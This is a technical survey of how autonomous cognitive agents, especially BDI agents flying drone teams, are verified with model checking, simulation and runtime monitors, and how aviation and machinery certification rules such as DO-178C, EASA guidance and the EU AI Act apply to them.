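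The simulated flights had not shown this because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. The researchers added one instruction to delete the belief, and AJPF then took almost two hours to confirm the property in 365 states. A tester could have found the error by simulating a landing with little fuel left, but would have had to think of that scenario. With AJPF, somebody had to think of the property but not the scenario.

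### Running a synthetic pilot through scripted missions

Developers can find more errors in simulation if they run many varied missions and don't have to watch each one. *Quality Engineering in the Development of an Intelligent Agent* (Halverson, Caisse and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for doing this with a synthetic pilot, an agent developed at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The pilot flies a simulated reconnaissance drone in 40-minute missions and exchanges text messages with two human teammates, a navigator and a photographer. It runs on ACT-R and can forget things much as people do (Myers, 2016, *Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates*).

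People cannot sit through every test, so the developers replaced the teammates with scripts:

1. A control program runs a mission with simulated teammates and events in the environment.
2. The scripted missions use chat messages that people had typed in an earlier study.
3. Each mission produces files that trace the agent's actions, the state of the situation and events inside the program.
4. Analysis scripts look for poor performance and for differences from earlier output that the developers know to be good.

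Comparing the files with good output can reveal side effects. Suppose a change to how the pilot reads altitude limits delays its answers to questions about speed by two seconds. The mission might still succeed, but the comparison would show the delay. It would also flag harmless differences, and it cannot reveal a mistake that the "good" output already contains. A teammate's recorded reply may also no longer make sense if a new version of the pilot asks a different question.

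The published abstract doesn't include how many missions were run or how many errors were found. At normal speed, one computer would need about 28 days to run 1,000 missions. Even if all of them succeeded, the result would support only the claim that fewer than 0.3 percent of missions fail.

Freeman, who describes another Air Force testbed, reports that developers test such agents on very few scenarios, which never vary, and that the agents fail unpredictably when trainee pilots go beyond them. He adds that developers often judge agents by watching them, because simulators rarely measure their behaviour. With the system that Halverson and colleagues built, developers no longer need to do much of this watching, but the variety of the missions still depends on the developers' scripts.

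Scripted teammates also behave differently from people. Myers compared ten teams that included the synthetic pilot with ten all-human teams, each over five missions. The team scores did not differ significantly, but a comparison this small could miss a moderate difference. Navigators who worked with the synthetic pilot lost an average of 904 points over critical waypoints, compared with 682 for those in all-human teams, a difference just short of statistical significance. Myers suggests that the human teammates may have changed how they worked to make up for some of the pilot's weaknesses. Teammates following a fixed script would not adapt in this way, so a scripted mission could fail where a human team would have coped.

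### One description for the proof and the monitor

A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches a running system and reports when a stated rule or assumption is broken. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) generate both the monitor and the model for the proof from one description. This avoids the risk that a monitor written by hand after the proof might check something slightly different from what the proof assumed.

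1. A developer lists the beliefs the agent can receive and the actions it can take, then adds constraints in a language close to English. A "when" constraint allows one belief only while another holds. A "before" constraint fixes which of two events must come first. A "cause" constraint states that an action leads to a certain belief.
2. A compiler turns the list into a trace expression, a formal description of all permitted sequences of events. An event is an action, or the arrival or removal of a belief.
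3. From this expression, the software generates the random environment for AJPF and leaves out whatever the constraints forbid.
4. If the proof succeeds, the same expression drives the monitor. The monitor follows the running system event by event and raises an alarm when the expression does not permit the next event.

The researchers tried this on the cruise control, using Dennis's property that the car will always eventually believe that accelerating is safe or that it is braking. Without constraints, AJPF needed 7,378 states and 12 minutes 7 seconds. They then assumed that the driver accelerates only while it is safe to do so, and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. These assumptions reduced the check to 2,947 states and 4 minutes 33 seconds.

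In a second study, an agent steered a simulated version of NASA's Curiosity rover between four points on Mars. AJPF ran out of memory without constraints, but with nine constraints it checked a property of the patrol in 51 seconds, exploring 10,438 states.

A monitor can detect a broken assumption more easily than a violation of the property itself, because it can often identify the event that broke the assumption. A monitor cannot establish that something will never "eventually" happen. If the car has not braked after a minute, it may still brake later. Ferrando and colleagues note that one logic designed for monitoring has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for such cases.

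### What the car loses when an assumption fails

The original cruise control accelerated only when it believed this was safe, even if the driver was pressing the pedal. Ferrando and colleagues thought a car should not override its driver, so they changed the program to obey the driver. AJPF could then no longer prove the property without constraints, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation can prevent the car from ever braking. The proof succeeded with the constraints because they excluded such a driver from the model.

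The following sequence would break the assumption.

| Event | What the monitor has recorded | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| The car starts to believe that accelerating is safe | Safe; driver not accelerating | Yes |
| The driver presses the accelerator | Safe; driver accelerating | Yes |
| The driver releases it | Safe; driver not accelerating | Yes |
| The car stops believing that accelerating is safe | Not safe; driver not accelerating | Yes |
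| The driver presses the accelerator again | Not safe; driver accelerating | No, so the monitor raises an alarm |

Up to the last event, the proof guaranteed that the car would eventually brake or believe again that accelerating was safe. After that event, the guarantee no longer held, though the car might still brake, for example if the driver released the pedal. In the researchers' simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions could cause a crash, and the monitor reported the acceleration as it happened.

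The same alarm would not affect this property in the original program, because AJPF had proved it without any constraints. Developers should therefore record which assumptions each proof depends on. An operator could then use an alarm to identify which guarantees no longer hold.

Both assumptions could easily fail in ordinary driving. The first requires that accelerating stay safe for as long as the driver does it. If the car ahead braked while the driver's foot was still on the pedal, the monitor would raise an alarm at once. The second is doubtful because cruise control can bring a car up to the speed limit without the driver's help. Such alarms help developers find which assumptions to drop during testing, but people would soon learn to ignore them if they were frequent in operation.

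Some failures produce no event for the monitor to detect. Ferrando and colleagues specified that the command to open the rover's camera mast always leads to the belief that the mast is open, then made the mast fail to open. The monitor raised the alarm only when the rover gave its next command, to turn the wheels. A drone could fly on for some time with a failed camera before another event exposed the problem. A monitor with a clock could instead raise the alarm if the expected belief did not arrive within five seconds.

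Monitoring took an average of about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the car and 0.68 for the rover, and neither the time per event nor the memory use grew noticeably over runs of up to 500 events. At ten events per second, the rover's monitor would use less than 1 percent of a processor's time. Both studies used simulations, so they show that the monitor can detect a broken assumption, but they don't measure how often assumptions would break on real roads or Martian terrain.

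The monitor also receives only the beliefs that the sensor software reports. If that software wrongly reports that accelerating is safe, the monitor may accept every event while the car heads for a collision. To catch this error, developers need a second source of information, such as another sensor whose readings a monitor can compare with those of the first.

### What should follow an alarm

If an alarm occurs during testing, developers can correct the description and repeat the proof. For alarms in operation, Ferrando and colleagues suggest involving a person or switching to a failsafe system.

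A human operator may not have enough time to respond to an alarm. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 160 knots cover 20,000 feet in about 37 seconds, and the turn in Webster and colleagues' simulator would take 13 of those seconds. An operator with eight drones would have to notice the alarm, find the right drone and understand the problem in the remaining 24 seconds or so. Webster and colleagues assume that a remote pilot can take control at any point, but this requires a working data link. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* warns that an unmanned aircraft that loses its link could become an "uncontrolled missile" and needs a fallback on board. The drone therefore has to start a safe response by itself, and the operator can change it if there is time. Somebody must decide before the flight what that response will be and who may cancel it.

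Stopping is often the obvious choice for a ground robot, but an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air. A rotor drone can hover, but this drains its battery and may keep it within range of a missile unit. If it lands immediately, it may come down on a road. Webster and colleagues suggest that an aircraft that briefly loses contact could keep to its flight plan for a few seconds while the link recovers.

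The car presents a different difficulty, because a monitor that braked when the driver accelerated would override the driver, which the researchers had changed the program to prevent. They would have to decide whether a broken assumption justifies an exception.

A fallback must not depend on whatever has just failed. If a drone's satellite position disagrees with its other sensors, flying home by satellite navigation is a poor response. Developers also need to verify the fallback, because a proof that covers only normal operation provides no evidence about what happens after the switch to the fallback. They need to run it in the simulator too, starting from many points in the mission.

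In a team, one drone's fallback affects the others. If a camera drone flies home after an alarm, its radar partner can no longer classify targets. In the German prototype, the whole team would suspend its search and regroup. Even rare false alarms can therefore disrupt a mission. Suppose each of eight drones produces ten events per second, and its monitor raises one false alarm in every 100,000 events. The team would then produce 288,000 events and about three false alarms an hour.

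Several drones may also switch to their fallbacks at once. A jammed radio channel could send all eight home along the same route, unable to tell each other where they are. Developers could keep the drones apart by giving each one its own altitude and route before take-off. If only one drone has a problem and can still fly safely, it might do less harm by finishing its current sector alone than by leaving immediately.

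### Monitors spread over a team

Some rules concern several drones at once. For example, a radar drone may leave for a meeting point only if the camera drone is still waiting for it. A central monitor could check this rule by collecting events from both drones, but it would depend on the same radio link that the drones use. Delayed reports could also cause it to reconstruct the events in the wrong order.

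Developers can instead divide the checking among the drones. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* mentions DecAMon, an algorithm that uses the protocols agents should follow to monitor their communication without a central monitor.

In the late-acceptance example, the radar drone's own monitor would detect no problem. The camera drone's monitor could detect it when the acceptance arrived, but would have to warn the radar drone over the link that had just delayed a message.

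The developers might change the protocol so that the radar drone waits for a confirmation before it leaves. But if the confirmation gets lost, the radar drone will stay put while the camera drone expects it. Adding another confirmation only moves the uncertainty to the new last message. This is the two generals' problem: if a link can lose any message, no fixed exchange can make both sides certain that they will act together. The developers have to choose whether it is less harmful for the radar drone to wait in vain or to fly to an empty meeting point. A monitor with a deadline can then limit how long the error lasts.

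Separate monitors can also miss a problem that every drone contributes to, such as several subteams crowding the same corridor. To detect this, the monitors would have to exchange positions or planned routes, and the rule would have to state how many drones may use the corridor at once.

### Monitors around learned planners

Developers can prove much less in advance about a planner that uses a neural network or language model, so they have to rely more on checks during the mission. These checks could run in the execution monitors described in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) or in the separate safety agent described in *Safe-ROS* (2025).

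Ferrando and colleagues' approach would need some changes for a language model, which may have no separate record of its beliefs. A monitor could still observe sensor reports and commands to the flight controls. Suppose a rule forbids routes through any sector that has been reported closed and not yet reported reopened. The monitor receives a report that sector 4 has closed, and the language model then proposes a route through it. A monitor that only observes would raise an alarm as the drone set off. To prevent the flight, the monitor must receive the command before the flight controls do and be able to block it.

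The software could then ask the model for another route. If the model proposed a forbidden route 20 percent of the time and its attempts were independent, three attempts would all fail in 0.8 percent of cases. But the attempts may not be independent, because the same misleading text could cause the same mistake each time. The software therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts and a fixed route to use if they all fail.

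The monitor also needs reliable information about the mission. If it used the same misleading status reports as the language models in Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated flights, it could accept an unfinished mission as complete. It would do better to keep its own list of the mission's legs and mark each one finished only when the drone's position confirms it.

The monitor protects the drone, and its log can also help developers. If a new version of the language model raises blocked routes from 2 to 30 per 1,000 proposals, they know its behaviour has changed, even if every mission still succeeds. They can use the simulator to rerun the situations that produced the blocked routes and look for similar routes the rules failed to block.

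## What certification rules ask and where cognitive agents do not fit

An aviation authority approves an aircraft type or a piece of equipment, not an agent, a proof or a monitor by itself. Evidence about the software is one part of the case for approval. For that part, authorities in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (2011), which an international committee wrote with conventional programs in mind.

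The developer first submits a plan that describes the software, how serious a failure would be and how the developer will produce the evidence. At the end, the developer submits an index that identifies the exact software version, along with a summary of the work done and the problems still open. The developer usually keeps the requirements, reviews and test results, and the authority's specialists can inspect samples of them. The specialists decide whether the developer has met the standard's objectives, which is a narrower question than whether the agent makes good decisions.

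A military authority would be responsible for certifying the German drones, and it can set its own rules. Civil rules would apply if a company used the same agents to find shipping containers lost at sea. A radar drone would locate a container and a camera drone would identify it. Instead of avoiding missile units, the drones would have to avoid the crewed helicopters that serve nearby oil platforms.

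Even then, DO-178C might not apply. Under EU drone law, an operator can fly many medium-risk missions after assessing the risk and obtaining an authorisation. The full software evidence becomes relevant for riskier flights, such as flying large drones over crowds.

### How serious a failure would be

Safety engineers first work out the worst effect that a software error could have on the aircraft and on people. This determines the software's level and how much evidence certification requires.

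| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | As for B, and each condition must be shown to affect its decision independently |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | As for C, and every decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No such measurement |

Level E, for software that cannot affect safety, has no objectives. Someone other than the author must check the work for 30 objectives at level A and 2 at level D.

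If a drone fails to avoid a helicopter, people may die, so its avoidance software would probably need level A or B. If it photographs the wrong container, the company wastes fuel, which might justify level D. In the German design, these functions are hard to certify at different levels because one agent ranks flight safety and the mission in the same goal hierarchy. An error in a photography plan could delay an avoidance plan, so the whole agent would need the higher level.

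Developers could separate the two functions, as *Safe-ROS* does with its small safety agent. DO-178C allows software of different levels on one computer if a protected boundary prevents the less critical part from disturbing the more critical part. The mission agent could then meet only 26 objectives instead of 69 or 71. But the boundary must also stop the mission agent from switching off the avoidance function or ignoring its commands.

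### Which requirement explains a plan

Under DO-178C, developers refine the system's needs into high-level requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to write code from. They must be able to trace each requirement to its code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. The tests must also cover abnormal conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among them.

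A BDI agent fits the first part of this scheme well. "Identify every container detected in the area" can serve as a high-level requirement. The plan for a high pass is almost source code and is detailed enough to be a low-level requirement, so developers can trace one to the other. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that developers cannot do this with a neural network because people cannot interpret its numerical weights.

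Combinations of plans are harder to trace to requirements than single plans. Suppose that cloud spoils a high pass, the drone merges with a distant subteam, and it then tries a low pass with little fuel left. Each step belongs to a plan that has a requirement, but nobody wrote a requirement for the sequence, which results from the three plans, the weather and the interpreter (the program that selects and runs plans). A reviewer who asked which requirement explained the sequence would be referred to "identify every container", which is broad enough to explain almost anything the drone did.

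Developers cannot write a requirement for each sequence, since even a small agent may have trillions of them. They can instead write limits that apply to all sequences, for example that a drone shall never begin a low pass unless it will have ten minutes of fuel left on landing. Reviewers can trace such a limit, and testers can check it. The limit does not cover whether the drone should have merged with the distant subteam, so developers would need further requirements for mission performance.

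DO-178C also requires developers to pass "derived" requirements, which come from design decisions rather than from a higher-level requirement, to the safety engineers. Failure handling produces many of them. For example, the company asked for photographs, but a developer decided that a drone may hand a container over to another drone. The safety engineers might notice that the handover brings a second drone into the helicopters' path, but only if the developer presents the backup plan as a requirement rather than as a detail of the code.

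### How two tests can cover the whole interpreter

DO-178C requires developers to derive tests from requirements, then measure which code those tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose.

With a BDI agent, this measurement can produce a perfect score while revealing almost nothing. Take a very simple interpreter that makes three decisions:

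- Is there a usable plan that the agent hasn't tried?
- Does the plan have another step?
- Did the step fail?

Suppose an agent has a single plan with one step. In the first test, the step succeeds, and the answers are yes (a plan is usable), yes (it has a step), no (the step did not fail) and no (there is no further step). In the second test, the step fails, and the answers are yes (a plan is usable), yes (it has a step), yes (the step failed) and no (no plan is left). Together, the two tests cover both outcomes of each of the three decisions.

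If the developers now load a library of 62 actions and trillions of paths, coverage of the interpreter will still be 100 percent because they have added no interpreter code. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a similar problem with neural networks, where a single test can exercise all the code because every input passes through every neuron.

The tests derived from requirements should exercise the plans, but the coverage measurement doesn't reveal plans that those tests miss. Suppose a developer leaves in the library a demonstration plan for flying a drone low past an audience. No requirement covers it, so no test uses it. In a conventional program the coverage report would show the unused code, but here it would show only that the interpreter was fully covered. The plan might first run when every better plan had failed.

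The remedy is to measure coverage of the plans too. Suppose a plan allows the low pass only if the drone has enough fuel, no helicopter is near and the sea is calm. For level C, the tests would have to execute each step of the plan. For level B, they would also have to make the whole condition true in one test and false in another. For level A, they would have to show that each of the three facts can change the result on its own. That takes four tests, one with all three facts true and one for each fact in which only that fact is false.

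DO-178C also requires developers at levels A to C to check how components affect each other through shared data and control. In a BDI agent, much of this interaction happens through beliefs, as when one plan updates the fuel estimate and another relies on it. Listing which plans write and read each belief, then testing each writer with each reader, would be more likely to reveal the fuel problem than testing plans separately. The standard does not require testing every possible sequence of plans, even at level A.

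### Code or data

Whether developers have to measure coverage of the plans depends partly on whether the authority regards the plan library as code or data. DO-178C uses the term "parameter data items" for data that changes how software behaves without changing the executable program. An airline's engine limits could be an example. Developers may verify such data separately from the program if they meet several conditions. They must test that the program handles every file that follows the permitted format, withstands files that don't, and behaves in ways they can verify for all the permitted contents.

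A table of minimum heights could meet these conditions. The interpreter treats a plan library as a data file, but the library may contain any plan a developer could write in the agent language. Nobody can verify in advance how the drone would behave with every possible plan.

DO-332, the DO-178C supplement on object-oriented and related techniques, gives another reason to treat plans as code. It covers programs that run other programs, and warns that developers may wrongly classify the instructions such a program interprets as data, and then fail to verify them fully. A plan contains steps, conditions and calls to other goals, so it controls what the drone does next, as code does. It is sounder to verify the interpreter once, then develop each plan library as software with its own requirements, tests and coverage. When a plan changed, a developer could keep the evidence about the interpreter,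 but would have to reassess that plan and those that share goals or beliefs with it.

The same question arises when an operator reorders the goals during a mission. The company could treat the goal order as an operating input, like the altitude a pilot selects on an autopilot. The developers would then have to verify the drones' behaviour for every order the controls permit.

DO-178C also recognises user-modifiable software, which users may change within approved limits without seeking the authority's approval again. The developer must protect the rest of the software from the change, and the user becomes responsible for the modified part. This could let users change the order in which the drones search sectors, but not rank the mission above avoiding helicopters, because no boundary would then protect the safety function from the change.

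If the company instead offered a menu of a few approved orders, the developers would also have to show that nobody could select any other order by accident. An operator who wanted an order not on the menu would need a new version of the software, with new evidence, which could take months.

### Credit for proofs and tools

DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with mathematical analysis. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it might not. Developers must justify their assumptions and show that each formula correctly expresses the requirement. A reviewer should therefore reject the satellite property that Dennis and colleagues printed with "and" in place of "or", even though the model checker accepted it.

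Developers who prove low-level requirements instead of testing them also need a substitute for coverage measurement. They must show that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that the requirements together describe the whole function, and that the code contains no unexplained parts or unintended data flows. To do this for the plans, they would have to account for the leftover demonstration plan and find gaps like the throttle setting for which the Soar copilot had no rule.

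The proof would not replace all tests. AJPF examines the agent's program on a developer's computer, but the drone runs compiled software on its own processor, so developers would have to show that compilation preserves the proved property. DO-333 still requires tests on the aircraft's computer. AJPF also cannot represent deadlines, so a requirement to turn away within two seconds would need a different analysis.

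Authorities also have to trust the tools. DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool when they rely on its output without checking it, and DO-330 sets out how. The effort depends on what an error in the tool could do:

| What the tool could do wrong | Example | Qualification level for level A software |
|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software | A toolkit that turns a goal diagram into the program that flies | 1 (strictest) |
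| Miss an error, when developers also use its result to skip other work | A model checker whose result also justifies leaving out a runtime check | 4 |
| Miss an error in the step it automates | A model checker used only for that step | 5 |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues' translator from Soar to nuXmv shows why a verification tool needs qualification. One wrong type declaration made nuXmv prove false properties. Ferrando and colleagues' compiler produces both the model for the proof and the monitor that runs during operation. If the monitor ran on a drone, an error in the compiler could introduce an error into the airborne software, so the compiler would need stricter qualification.

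The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes a similar distinction for tools that use AI. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. Developers could therefore let a language model draft plans for the drones before a mission, provided they verified each plan as they would a colleague's. They could not use the same argument for a model that wrote plans in flight.

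### An agent that learns after approval

*Towards DO-178C Certification of Adaptive Learning UAV Agents Designed with a Cognitive Architecture* (Pyrgies, 2020) claims that existing rules could accommodate an agent that learns. The agent would control a drone that stops rogue drones near civil airports. Pyrgies says it is difficult to show under DO-178C that the agent's functions are complete, correct and testable, and that the agent can adapt. Pyrgies proposes combining a tool qualified under DO-330, formal methods under DO-333, and model-based development and verification under DO-331.

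This was a plan for a dissertation, including a field test, that Pyrgies meant to finish by the end of 2022. It is therefore a claim about what might work, without certification evidence to support it.

The main obstacle is that an authority approves a specific version of the software. If the agent learns in flight to approach rogue drones from behind, it is no longer running quite the same program. One way to apply Pyrgies's proposal would be to qualify the learning procedure as a tool that writes airborne software. At level A, that takes about as much work as developing the software itself. Even a perfectly built learning procedure could produce a bad rule from misleading experience, for example if every rogue drone the agent had encountered was slow.

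Developers might instead fix limits on the drone's behaviour, by proving that no learned rule can make it enter a runway's approach path. This would support a claim that the drone is safe, but not that it does its job well, because the agent could still learn to chase rogue drones badly. If the agent learns only before take-off, developers can freeze the rules and verify that version, as Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues did with the Soar agent for pilots' checklists.

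### Europe's position in late 2026

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, and opened it for comment for three months. EASA describes it as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI that learns from data, and that knowledge-based and hybrid systems are to follow. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, by September 2026, EASA had yet to publish its responses to the comments or a second proposal for the individual fields of aviation.

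Until these rules are final, EASA handles AI projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product. It bases them on its non-binding concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only machine learning models trained on labelled examples before use, and only in functions below levels A and B.

In June 2026, the agency released a third concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, for comment until 12 August. It adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). It also covers "advanced automation", where the person responsible may be far away or absent.

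EASA ranks AI by how much human involvement it keeps. At level 1, the AI assists a person. At level 2, it can decide and act while a person oversees it, and at level 3 it works with limited human intervention or none. The container drones would fit level 2 as long as an operator was monitoring them and could override them. A drone that lost its link and had to choose its own way home would be closer to level 3. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and expects the person to have a workable role even in abnormal situations. The German finding that operators lost track of the overall situation with more than six drones would count against a claim of level 2 oversight for a team of eight.

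It is less clear whether a BDI agent counts as AI under this framework. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of the concept paper, reports that EASA distinguishes traditional programs, in which people write and can trace every rule, from knowledge-based AI, in which a reasoning engine draws its own conclusions from stored knowledge.

The developers of the container drones could argue that their software is a traditional program because people wrote every plan and condition, and the interpreter only selects among them. EASA could answer that nobody wrote down the combinations, and that an agent that derives "my subteam has no radar" from other beliefs is drawing conclusions. EASA's argument is stronger for agents that use general rules of inference than for those that only match events to plans.

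An agent classed as a traditional program would need only the evidence under DO-178C. For one classed as knowledge-based AI, the summary describes additional evidence that the stored knowledge is correct, complete and representative of the conditions in which the system will operate. This evidence would address a weakness of plan libraries. Dennis and colleagues found that the satellite agent had no plan for a thruster that broke again after repair, although all the plans it did have could have been traced and tested.

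A hybrid agent may fall under both kinds of guidance. If a neural network identifies containers and a BDI agent decides what to do about them, developers would need evidence about the network's training data and the agent's plans. They would also have to test the connection between the two, because the agent treats the network's output as a belief.

### The joint standard and the American approach

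The engineering bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in aviation in 2019. It is writing a standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, that covers only machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first edition to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after deployment. Developers may not use that edition for functions above level C.

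The container drones' image classifier could fit within those limits if an error would at worst have a major effect. The standard would not cover the plan library. It also would not cover a network that warned of helicopters, if missing one could be catastrophic.

The committee aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The page also lists a study of reinforcement learning, expected in mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried the standard might arrive too late to support its rules, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thought it emphasised the development process over evidence about the finished model.

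The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Applicants use existing regulations as far as possible, and the agency settles new questions in documents called issue papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The manufacturer, Collins Aerospace, chose a level D function because the pilot could ignore the advice. The agreement set out what evidence the company would provide about the network's operating conditions, training data and performance.

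With this approach, DO-178C would probably still apply to a fixed BDI agent, with an issue paper for open points such as the coverage of plans. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and its first approvals are for learned AI. In its roadmap, the FAA also tells applicants not to personify AI and holds people responsible for the AI's decisions. A developer would therefore do better to describe a drone's "belief" as a stored record with known sources, and its "intention" as the plan the program has selected.

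The FAA also expects measurements for learned models, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Developers could supply these for the image classifier. For a plan library, an average error means little, because one wrong condition can be fatal after a thousand missions in which it did no harm. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US research project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such technologies with confidence.

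### Robots on the ground

Robots on the ground fall under different rules. In the EU, Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 was set to replace the older directive on 20 January 2027. It lets manufacturers assess most machines themselves but requires an outside body to assess safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

Suppose a warehouse robot runs a BDI agent that stops when it believes a person is in the way. If that belief comes from a laser scanner with fixed limits, the provision on machine learning does not apply, though the manufacturer must still meet the regulation's general safety requirements. If the robot instead relies on a camera system that keeps improving its recognition of people during use, an outside body must assess that system. It is unclear from the wording whether a network frozen after training still counts as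 "self-evolving".

Some of the general requirements suit cognitive agents well. Autonomous mobile machines need a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and stop the machine or send it to a safe position. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must not take the machine beyond its defined task and area, and must keep data on safety-related decisions for a year. A log of an agent's beliefs, goals and plans could supply much of that data.

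ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, contains little about how a robot chooses its tasks. A factory robot arm can therefore run an elaborate agent if independent safety functions limit its speed, force and reach whatever the agent decides. The 2025 revision states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly and incorporates guidance on robots that work beside people, which ISO had published separately in 2016. This arrangement is harder to use for a robot that searches rubble, because stopping at the wrong moment can itself be dangerous, and the standard was not written for such robots. Fisher and colleagues surveyed the field in 2020 and found that most standards contained little about autonomy or uncertainty.

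The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It covers systems that infer their outputs from encoded knowledge, but not software that only carries out rules written by people, so classifying a BDI agent raises the same question as under EASA's guidance. For aircraft, the Act's requirements apply to developers through EASA's rules. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that the EU had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products, so the Machinery Regulation would apply to robots for at least a year and a half before those duties could.

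### Rules for one machine and rules for a team

| Rules | Fixed symbolic agent | Learned component | Team of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and supplements | Covered as software | Cover the code that runs it, but not its training | No specific objectives |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | Not covered | Fixed models up to level C | No specific scope |
| EASA's 2025 proposal | Left for later | Covered | Not its subject |
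| EASA's Proposed Issue 03 | Covered if it counts as knowledge-based AI | Covered | Its "teaming" is between people and AI |
| Machinery Regulation | General requirements | Outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions | Machines controlled as one whole |
| ISO 10218 | Through the robot's safety functions | Through the robot's safety functions | Robots in one industrial installation |
| AI Act | Covered if it infers its outputs | Covered; main duties if high-risk | No separate category |

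The Machinery Regulation comes closest to treating a team as one product. Its definition of machinery includes groups of machines arranged and controlled "so that they function as an integral whole". A company that joined ten warehouse robots under one control system could become the manufacturer of the combination and have to assess risks that no single robot presents, such as two robots trapping a person between them. The definition fits a fixed installation better than robots that form and dissolve teams as they work.

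Aviation rules on drone teams mostly concern the pilot. Since 2016, the FAA's Part 107, which covers small drones, has barred one person from flying several at once without a waiver. When considering a waiver, the FAA can ask how the pilot will keep control, but the rule does not define what evidence is required about the drones' joint decisions.

Two approved aircraft could therefore exchange the late acceptance from the earlier example. Each would meet its own requirements, yet the radar drone could fly to an empty meeting point, perhaps through airspace that a helicopter is using. To prevent this, somebody has to write a requirement for the pair, allocate parts of it to each drone and test them together over a slow radio link. If different companies make the drones, DO-178C does not specify who should do this.

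Updates add to the problem because each aircraft has its own approved software version. Suppose the company is updating its four radar drones and four camera drones. Zero to four drones of each type could have the new version, so there are 25 possible combinations. Testing only teams with matching software would cover two of them.

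## Proposed routes to certifying agents that decide

Conventional airborne software has an established path to certification, but according to NASA's *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, it is unclear whether autonomous systems have one. Researchers have proposed several routes. Developers could sort an agent's decisions by type and provide different evidence for each, hold the agent to the standard of a human pilot, ask for permission in stages, or make a single argument for the whole system. The drones that look for lost containers near oil platforms are a useful test of these proposals because they must avoid helicopters, regroup after losses and sometimes act where no rule applies.

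### Reactions, rules and principles

Certification often assumes that engineers can list every hazard beforehand and that the list won't change during the system's life. Fisher and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for machines in surroundings nobody can fully predict, and even more for machines that learn. They propose dividing a machine's decisions into three layers.

The reactions layer makes quick adjustments, as an autopilot does. The rules layer applies written rules to anticipated situations. The principles layer takes over when no rule fits or when obeying a rule would be dangerous. It works from general priorities, such as protecting people before property, a kind of judgement that pilots call airmanship.

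Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that developers know different things about the surroundings at each layer, and so can offer different evidence for each.

| Layer | Example from the drone team | What developers can model | Methods available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Holding altitude in a gust | Continuous physical behaviour | Proofs about control equations, testing, runtime monitors |
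| Rules | Turning right for an oncoming helicopter | A list of anticipated situations | Model checking, other proofs, automatic code analysis, testing, runtime monitors |
| Principles | Choosing where to come down after an engine failure | Priorities, but not the situations themselves | Model checking of the agent's choices, runtime monitors; no testing method known to the researchers |

The framework does not assign a regulator to each layer. An aviation authority already has specialists who can assess the first two layers, but somebody would also have to decide whether the priorities in the third are acceptable. Fisher and colleagues expect this decision to require agreement between government, manufacturers and the public.

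Fisher and colleagues include unmanned aircraft among their seven case studies. They rate the amount of existing regulation as medium and the potential harm as very high, because an aircraft could fall on people or hit another aircraft. For the reactions layer, developers would show that the autopilot can fly in a wide range of realistic conditions. For the rules layer, they could check the agent's choices against the Rules of the Air. For the principles layer, Fisher and colleagues cite only an early study in which an aircraft ranked possible outcomes ethically when no rule covered its situation.

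A camera drone with a failing engine could come down beside a supply ship, land on a platform's helicopter deck without permission, or cross a closed area to reach what looks like empty water. If its agent ranks people's safety above obeying boundaries, the drone will cross the closed area. Developers could prove that the agent always chooses the option it ranks highest. But the area may be closed because divers are working there, so an agent allowed to override a rule needs to know what the rule protects. Otherwise, it could endanger people while following a sound principle.

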